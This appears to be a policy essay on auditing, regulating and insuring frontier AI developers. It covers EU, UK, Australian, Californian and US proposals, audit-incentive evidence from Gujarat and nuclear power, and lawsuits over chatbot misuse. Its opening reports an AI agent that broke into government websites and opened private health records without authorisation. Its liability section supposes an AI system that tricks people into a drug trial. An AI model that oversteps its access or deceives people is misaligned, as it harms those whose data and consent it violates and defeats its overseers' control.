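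Companies also miss problems they would want to know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to collect Australian health data got into three government websites and opened private files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not detect the breach until August and told the government only in September, through a low-level public email inbox. The agent acted without authorisation, so this was not misuse, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor. But a company that takes two months to notice a break-in by its own agent may be no quicker to notice one directed by a customer.

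### Four kinds of outside check

Governments and companies have tried or proposed four main designs. The table describes each in its usual form, with the nearest current example.

| | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator (EU AI Office) | Government | Taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand, including documents, staff interviews and the model | It can fine a company or take a model off the market |
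| Technical institute (UK AISI) | Government | Taxpayers | Whatever companies agree to show it | Nothing; it can warn ministers and publish results |
| Licensed private auditor (California) | The company under audit | The company | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing; it can refuse to approve |
| Embedded evaluator (promised by Anthropic and OpenAI) | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Usually the company | Daily work and unreleased models, if the agreement allows | Nothing; it can raise the alarm early |

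Only the regulator has its own power to enforce commitments. The other three can still help a regulator that lacks the staff to test models itself, and most of the new proposals combine two or more of them.

### Regulators and institutes

The European Union has the strongest regulator so far. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, the office was adding 38 people and can interview a company's staff during an investigation. The Act also lets the office test a model or appoint experts to do so. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.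 The office has had these powers for only four months, so there is little record of how it uses them.

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) describes how it tests models, does its own research and passes information between companies and officials. Companies cooperate partly because AISI is good at the work and partly because its officials can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, which a private auditor rarely gets. This arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could delay or refuse access, and AISI could do little except complain.

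Australia began with an AI safety institute and now plans to add a regulator. In December 2025 it dropped plans for mandatory rules and announced an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister changed course in July 2026 and said the government would try to legislate national AI standards, including for AI companies. The government learned of the Medicare breach in September, and on 10 November 2026 ministers announced that they would legislate for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Frontier companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up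 with new standards. The institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age.

None of this is law, and a bill is not due until 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the government has yet to settle, including which companies the rules would cover, how much evaluators could see and how large the penalties would be. The government also hasn't decided whether it could use a company's incident report as evidence against that company. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on such use to encourage early reporting. The government's review of the breach suggested creating a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The federal police say they have not investigated OpenAI because nobody formally reported a crime.

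### Private auditors in California and Illinois

California has decided who may audit AI companies, but it has no AI inspectorate. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 do not require any company to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, handles conflicts of interest and is free from the audited company's control. The company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that mislead it or lose their independence. Each organisation must report every year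 on its methods and changes to its funding, though it can redact trade secrets and security details.

Companies have some reason to hire such an auditor anyway, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers immunity from civil suits if a private body certified their models. Legislators removed that provision, which would have given companies a strong motive to look for the most lenient certifier.

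AB 1405's requirements are mandatory, but they apply to auditors rather than AI companies. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting a "covered" audit in California. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, which would have been a much better safeguard against auditors who hope to be hired. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. The penalty for a violation is removal from the register and possible referral to the attorney general.

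The definition of a covered audit leaves a gap because it includes only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm probably doesn't have to register if it tests whether a model can help build a weapon but doesn't judge anyone's compliance.

#### What Newsom did next

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The statutes had allowed until 2028 and 2029. The order did not change when registration becomes compulsory, because a governor can't amend a statute.

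Newsom also asked officials and outside experts whether the state should go further, including by placing verification organisations inside the leading laboratories. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of the largest developers (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

In November, the experts recommended that the state set the standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests, get the access needed to run them and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also asked the state to consider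 assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

The report would also let officials order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. This power would be useful when a model on a company's servers is helping an attacker, but it would not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

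All this needs legislation, and the California legislature could not take up new bills until 7 December. Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Companies based in California will therefore probably have to hire auditors to comply with Illinois law, while California regulates the auditors' conduct only when they check compliance with Californian rules.

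### Why it matters who chooses the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to go easy on that client. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is unusually open about this. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told the California Senate in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they test. Auditors also depend on the companies' goodwill for access. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024.

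The best evidence on how much it matters who does the checking comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. About half kept the old arrangement for two years, and the researchers made four changes to it for the rest.

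1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent, and many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Gujarat later adopted random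 assignment as policy.

A second team can catch dishonest auditors by repeating only some of their measurements. If the team rechecks one reading in five at random, and an auditor has falsified ten, it has about a 90 percent chance of rechecking at least one of the false readings.

The trial tested the four changes mostly as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Applying the result to AI is even harder. A second team in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help with a virus. Gujarat also had many auditors and hundreds of plants. With three capable auditors and six AI developers, random assignment would keep sending the same people back to the same companies. Finally, the audits mattered to the plants because the regulator could close a plant, and no comparable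 power backs California's voluntary scheme.

More checking alone is not enough, either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment in which the same four economists helped the Gujarat regulator double its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Average pollution hardly fell, because the extra inspections mostly went to plants that were not among the worst polluters.

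Central payment and repeat tests are the parts of the Gujarat system that would transfer best to AI. A state could collect the fee from the developer and pay the auditor itself, and an institute such as AISI could rerun a random share of the auditor's tests. Neither requires agreement on a single measure of safety. It would also help to start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a banned user can open a new account.

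### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit shows only a few weeks of a company's conduct. Evaluators who work inside the company can also see how it uses new models before release, and they may be on site when executives overrule their own safety staff. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company in this way, and OpenAI said it would do the same. When such a promise is voluntary, the company still decides which evaluators to admit and what they may publish.

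Other industries have long had resident inspectors. At least two federal inspectors work full time at every American nuclear plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a Columbia University professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners in the largest banks. He found that the staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would probably need a fixed term, a salary paid by someone other than the company, and the right to contact a regulator without the company's permission.

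#### Inspection by competitors

The American nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years, spend around two weeks watching people work, and give the plant a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad rating is humiliating. The industry's insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums.

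Joseph Rees tells INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere would ruin them all. INPO had warned for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing letter, and the utility's two top executives soon left.

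The plants did become more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but federal rules became stricter over the same years and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much. The system also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

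The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure works best with a regulator behind it. Like the nuclear utilities, AI companies share an interest in preventing accidents, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But the utilities were mostly regional monopolies with few secrets from one another. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Google's engineers spend two weeks in its offices, and competition authorities might object if it did. Peer inspection of AI companies would have to stick to areas like physical security and the handling of dangerous accounts, where a visitor learns little about how to build a better model.

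### The White House Accord and the new Congress

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, to make a board committee responsible for them and to hire an external auditor. No court can enforce the accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. That could produce the first audits of all the leading American companies within months. But the companies will hire and pay the auditors themselves, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system.

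Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills proposed by members of the current one, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring approval before a developer may release an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. All three expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again in the new one.

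Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible, has published a framework that includes independent audits before release and enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, senior House Democrats have also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

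Passing a law will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 senators and up to 31 representatives to override a veto. Some Democrats want licences, while others want only standards. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties back compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers.

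Congress can take some steps without the president's support. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter rules, points out that committees can make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about safety tests whose results a company never published. Congress could also fund government testing through a spending bill that the president would find difficult to veto. These steps would give outsiders more information but would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

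### Regulating companies, models or uses

Each of these checks needs a rule about whom it covers. Most early proposals covered models above a certain size. Some laws cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead.

One objection to regulating models above a compute threshold is that the threshold soon stops matching the danger. SB 1047, for example, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As computing gets cheaper, such a threshold covers more ordinary models. It may also miss dangerous systems, because much of what a modern system can do comes from the software around the model and the computing power it uses while running. Rules on how AI is used, by contrast, burden the businesses that adopt it, which may then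 adopt less of it, and often miss risks specific to frontier development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Regulators already examine banks and insurers as whole institutions because their products change too quickly to approve one by one. Regulating AI companies this way also covers dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or steals research secrets.

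Auditing a company as a whole is particularly well suited to limiting misuse, because customer vetting, monitoring and the protection of model weights are company practices. An auditor can cover every model the company offers by examining these practices once.

One objection to a spending threshold is that dangerous work need not be expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost less than $6 million, although that figure left out staff and earlier experiments. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs far less. A company can also disguise its spending by moving research to an affiliate or a partner. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends the older approach, a threshold based on training compute, as a first filter. Training compute is easy to measure, developers know it before they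 release a model, and the threshold excludes nearly all small developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace all others, so part of this disagreement is about emphasis. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since its main duties fall only on developers that exceed a computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. For audits, a company threshold is the better starting point, because the few companies above it run the services that most people use. A legislature could also require audits of any developer whose model reaches a dangerous level in an official test, whatever the developer spends.

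### Whistleblowers

Employees see much of what a company doesn't show its auditors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the financial markets regulator 7 percent. In healthcare, where the law can give a whistleblower a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent. The study included only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. Still, it is a good argument for protecting employees who report wrongdoing, even where audits are compulsory.

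Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. SB 53 now prohibits California's frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who reports a problem what the company is doing about it. The California Legislature helped protect these employees' identities by exempting their reports from the public-records law.

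The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team may fall outside it. The November recommendations would extend it to contractors and former employees. Covering more people would not solve the other problem, California's very high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. If an OpenAI employee today went to the police on their own about a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, SB 53 would probably not protect them.

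Under Europe's broader system, the AI Office runs a confidential online tool through which people who work for AI companies can report violations of the AI Act. The tool may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco, because European law can't easily stop an American employer from firing her. AB 1405 also forbids registered auditors to retaliate against their own staff for reporting misconduct.

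### Capture, scarce experts and small firms

Critics of all four designs fear capture, meaning that the people who do the checking come to serve the companies they check. They usually cite Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because the agency lacked the staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the arrangement. Similar conditions exist in frontier AI, where the companies know their models better than anyone else and may be an inspector's best future employer.

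Without an outside check, the company inspects itself, so the same problem remains. The practical answer is to make capture harder. Someone other than the company can choose and pay the auditor, a second body can repeat some of the tests, and a longer ban on auditors joining the company would restore what California's legislators took out of AB 1405. Publishing results also helps, though results about hacking or biology may have to wait until the company has fixed the weakness.

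The shortage of experts may be more serious. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the plan for a regulator by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Few people can judge whether a model would help a virologist, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. Compulsory audits could also attract unqualified firms that fill in checklists.

Specialists are scarce, but there are also few companies to check. Assigning twenty full-time specialists to each of ten developers would take 200 people, whom a wealthy government could hire if it paid competitive salaries. Several countries could share them, since one good evaluation of a model sold worldwide is more useful than five hurried ones. The shortage is a reason to start with the largest developers and the most dangerous capabilities, but not to delay checks while companies continue their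 work.

Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest developers than to auditing smaller ones. An audit that costs $1 million would take 0.002 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Large companies could even welcome heavy rules, because such rules keep new competitors out. High thresholds that exempt small companies avoid most of these problems. SB 813 also requires the state to accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes, so they don't have to pay twice.

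Audit thresholds based on company size leave out a small developer whose model turns out to be unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing toxins. A full audit could bankrupt the company and would mostly examine things unrelated to that danger. A public institute could instead test that one ability at public expense, and require more of the company only if the test showed the model was dangerous.

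## Can liability and insurance make companies prevent misuse?

An auditor can show a company that its safeguards are weak, but the company may still decide that better ones cost too much. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, gives the company a financial reason to improve them. For example, OpenAI might hire more reviewers if it expected to compensate the victims whenever a customer used ChatGPT to plan a murder. But holding OpenAI liable is legally difficult because someone else committed the murder.

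### How a developer could owe money for someone else's crime

In the United States, a victim could sue a developer in three main ways. One is to claim negligence, which means showing that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the harm. Under a rough test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

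Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a product's dangerous design or inadequate warnings. The victim often has to show that a safer design was available, which comes close to proving negligence. This law covers products but not services, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a product.

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts mostly reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he would add developing frontier AI.

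In all three kinds of case, the company may escape liability because the criminal chose to commit the crime. A shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't liable when the buyer stabs someone. But a company usually remains liable if the crime is exactly what it should have guarded against. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability by blaming the stranger for assaulting the guest. AI companies publish safety frameworks that list hacking and biological weapons as dangers, so they would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such misuse. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen what a particular user did, or that they had no duty to act. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's violence, though California made an exception for therapists after a patient murdered Tatiana Tarasoff.

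New European Union liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a third party's act contributed to the harm. The victim must still prove the defect, and the rules exempt open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

### The cases in court

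No court seems to have decided yet whether an AI developer must pay for a crime its user committed. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone. Many of the other cases concern users who harmed themselves, which is not misuse.

The first seven Tumbler Ridge suits, filed in April, accused OpenAI of negligently failing to report the shooter and of supplying a defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). By November, a single federal judge in California was handling 41 suits from families, survivors, the province and the school district. OpenAI asked her on 18 November to dismiss them all. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that it had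 no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. It also argues that the therapists' rule does not apply because it is not a licensed psychotherapist. The judge would have to decide whether a company's relationship with a user is similar enough to a therapist's relationship with a patient for the rule to apply.

OpenAI also says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which helps it argue that it could not have foreseen this attack. The families respond that two employees had already judged the threat credible in June 2025. On 17 December the judge is scheduled to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a newspaper publisher's request to open the records.

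The suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University test a different theory, that ChatGPT helped the gunman directly. State authorities disclosed that it had given him information about when and where he would find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI replies that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This defence is fairly strong if the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, but much weaker if he had already revealed why he wanted them. In late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

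A stalking case in California may be the hardest for OpenAI to defend, if the allegations are true, because OpenAI had a warning that named both the user and the victim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's system closed a man's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that an employee restored it the next day. The man's former girlfriend later told OpenAI that he was stalking her. OpenAI allegedly promised to act but did nothing, and the police arrested him two months later.

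Earlier rulings offer little guidance. In 2025, a federal judge let claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before trial. Lawyers disagree about what she decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

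### When liability changes a company's behaviour

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. It saves $5 million in expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer that always had to pay for the harm would take it.

But many victims never sue, or can't prove what happened. If the developer pays in only one case in four, the precaution saves it only $1.25 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. A court can restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by four, unless the developer has too little money to pay them.

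| | Payment in each case the developer loses | Share of cases it loses | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend the $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | All | $5 million | Yes |
| Most cases never succeed | $100 million | One in four | $1.25 million | No |
| Damages multiplied by four | $400 million | One in four | $5 million | Yes |
| Multiplied damages, but the developer has only $50 million | $50 million | One in four | $0.6 million | No |

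The poorer developer would decline even if it lost every case, because halving the risk of losing $50 million saves it only $2.5 million.

Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insurer that covered the full $400 million would expect to pay out $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. If it charged developers that took the precaution $5 million less, they would spend the $3 million. This works only if the insurer can check who has taken the precaution. If it charges everyone the same, an insured developer has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard.

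### Charging for catastrophes in advance

No insurer could cover the worst cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, but an engineered pandemic could cost trillions. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $20 billion disaster has no additional financial reason to prevent a larger one.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for such risks when a smaller harm reveals them. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million.

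That example involves a system acting on its own, but the same reasoning would apply to misuse, for example if a terrorist's engineered virus made ten people ill and happened not to spread. The award might have to be larger. If only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a small harm and a lawsuit, the jury would have to award $20 billion for developers to expect to pay an average of $2 billion per deployment.

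Weil would add strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. His best argument for strict liability is that negligence law only makes companies adopt established precautions, whereas a company that must pay for harm even when it wasn't negligent has a reason to invent better ones. That matters for misuse because nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

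Weil's plan would require large changes to American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to one. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so the plan's punitive damages and insurance would conflict in the state where several of the leading developers are based.

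#### Can anyone prove that the model made the difference?

Even with new laws, victims of misuse would often be unable to prove causation. Courts normally ask whether the company's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a model raises a terrorist group's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent. If an attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is one in three. Victims would therefore lose every such case, even though the model accounts for a third of the successful attacks. On this kind of evidence, a developer would pay only if its model more than doubled the chance of success.

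A court could instead award a third of the damages, much as some American courts have divided liability among drug makers by market share. But someone would have to measure how much the AI helped. The results of Hong and colleagues' biology trial were consistent both with AI hindering novices and with it more than doubling their chance of success on a typical task, so lawyers on either side could cite them.

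Weil's plan also depends on small harms coming before large ones, and he accepts that it works badly if a catastrophe is likely to arrive without warning. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk. He would therefore reserve the heaviest punitive damages for small harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Juries would find it hard to judge which harms meet that test. Weil replies, correctly, that regulators have to make similar estimates, earlier and with less information. But a regulator can apply one estimate to every company, while two juries might reach figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

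#### Who would bear the cost?

Developers of open-weight models can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release, and a university that publishes one may earn nothing from it. If insurance were compulsory for every model, only rich companies could afford to release any. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified Llama model. That seems fair, since Meta would have chosen to give up control. Requiring insurance only for models with dangerous capabilities would exempt most open models, though it would still stop a small laboratory from releasing a dangerous one.

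Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could also harm victims if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. He leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so courts may well listen to his argument. It seems strongest when the victims are also customers, because they pay for the insurance through higher prices. It seems weaker for victims such as a hospital patient hurt in a cyberattack, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

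### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because utilities would not build reactors without cover. Each site now has to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor. The law caps liability at the resulting total of roughly $16 billion. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up the right to argue that they were careful or that a third party caused the accident, so they remain liable even if a criminal caused it.

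Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants a similar bargain for AI: developers would pay regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to insure. Weil rejects the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make the most capable AI safe, so developers should bear the whole risk. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set well above its assets costs the public little. They therefore disagree mainly about Weil's punitive damages, which would charge developers for the risk above the cap. Everyone can recognise a reactor accident, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

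Nuclear insurers seem to judge risk well. They inspect each site and charge more for worse ones, and their surcharges match the regulator's findings fairly closely. Trout's 2025 article cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found the insurers closer to the truth. But accurate premiums don't prove that insurance made plants take more care. The same plants also answered to federal inspectors and to INPO, the industry's own inspection body, and no study seems to have separated the effect of insurance from theirs.

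### Shielding gun makers from lawsuits

Congress took the opposite approach to guns. In the late 1990s Chicago and other cities sued gun makers and dealers over the cost of shootings. In 2000 Smith & Wesson, hoping to end the suits, promised safety locks and a code of conduct for its dealers. Gun owners boycotted the company, and it never carried out most of the agreement. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products.

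The main exceptions cover sellers who knowingly break laws on gun sales or marketing, or who supply a buyer they should know is dangerous. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook school used the marketing exception against Remington, whose insurers paid $73 million in 2022. Mexico tried to use it against Smith & Wesson and other firms, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its suit in 2025.

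Research on gun dealers suggests that lawsuits can change their behaviour. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2006) studied cities that sent undercover officers into shops and then sued the dealers who broke the rules. The flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46 percent in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but did not change significantly in Gary, Indiana. Because the cities used both undercover visits and lawsuits, the study can't show how much the lawsuits contributed. No study seems to have measured how the 2005 law affected the care that gun makers take.

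An AI company that runs its own service is more like the gun dealer than the gun maker, because it deals with customers and can refuse to serve them. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the maker. A legislature that wanted to protect AI developers from lawsuits could copy the exception for cases where the seller should know that a customer is dangerous. The stalking suit against OpenAI would probably fall within that exception.

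### Insurance and credit for audits in 2026

Insurers have started to limit what they cover. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and Trout reports that brokers expect them to pay for everyday problems such as wrong answers. But these policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst results of misuse. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

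New policies mostly cover mistakes made by AI tools rather than deliberate misuse. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, insures businesses that use AI agents and audits the agents against its own standard. Such policies help a shop whose chatbot promises the wrong refund, but they give a frontier developer little reason to stop people from using its models in a biological attack.

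Trout wants Congress to make the largest developers insure against specific catastrophes, preferably through an insurer that they own together. He thinks companies like Microsoft and Alphabet could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, but that an insurer would still correct their overconfidence. His employer could gain from wider demand for AI insurance, though he also reports evidence against insurers, who usually price the dangers they have thought of quite well and the others very badly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge.

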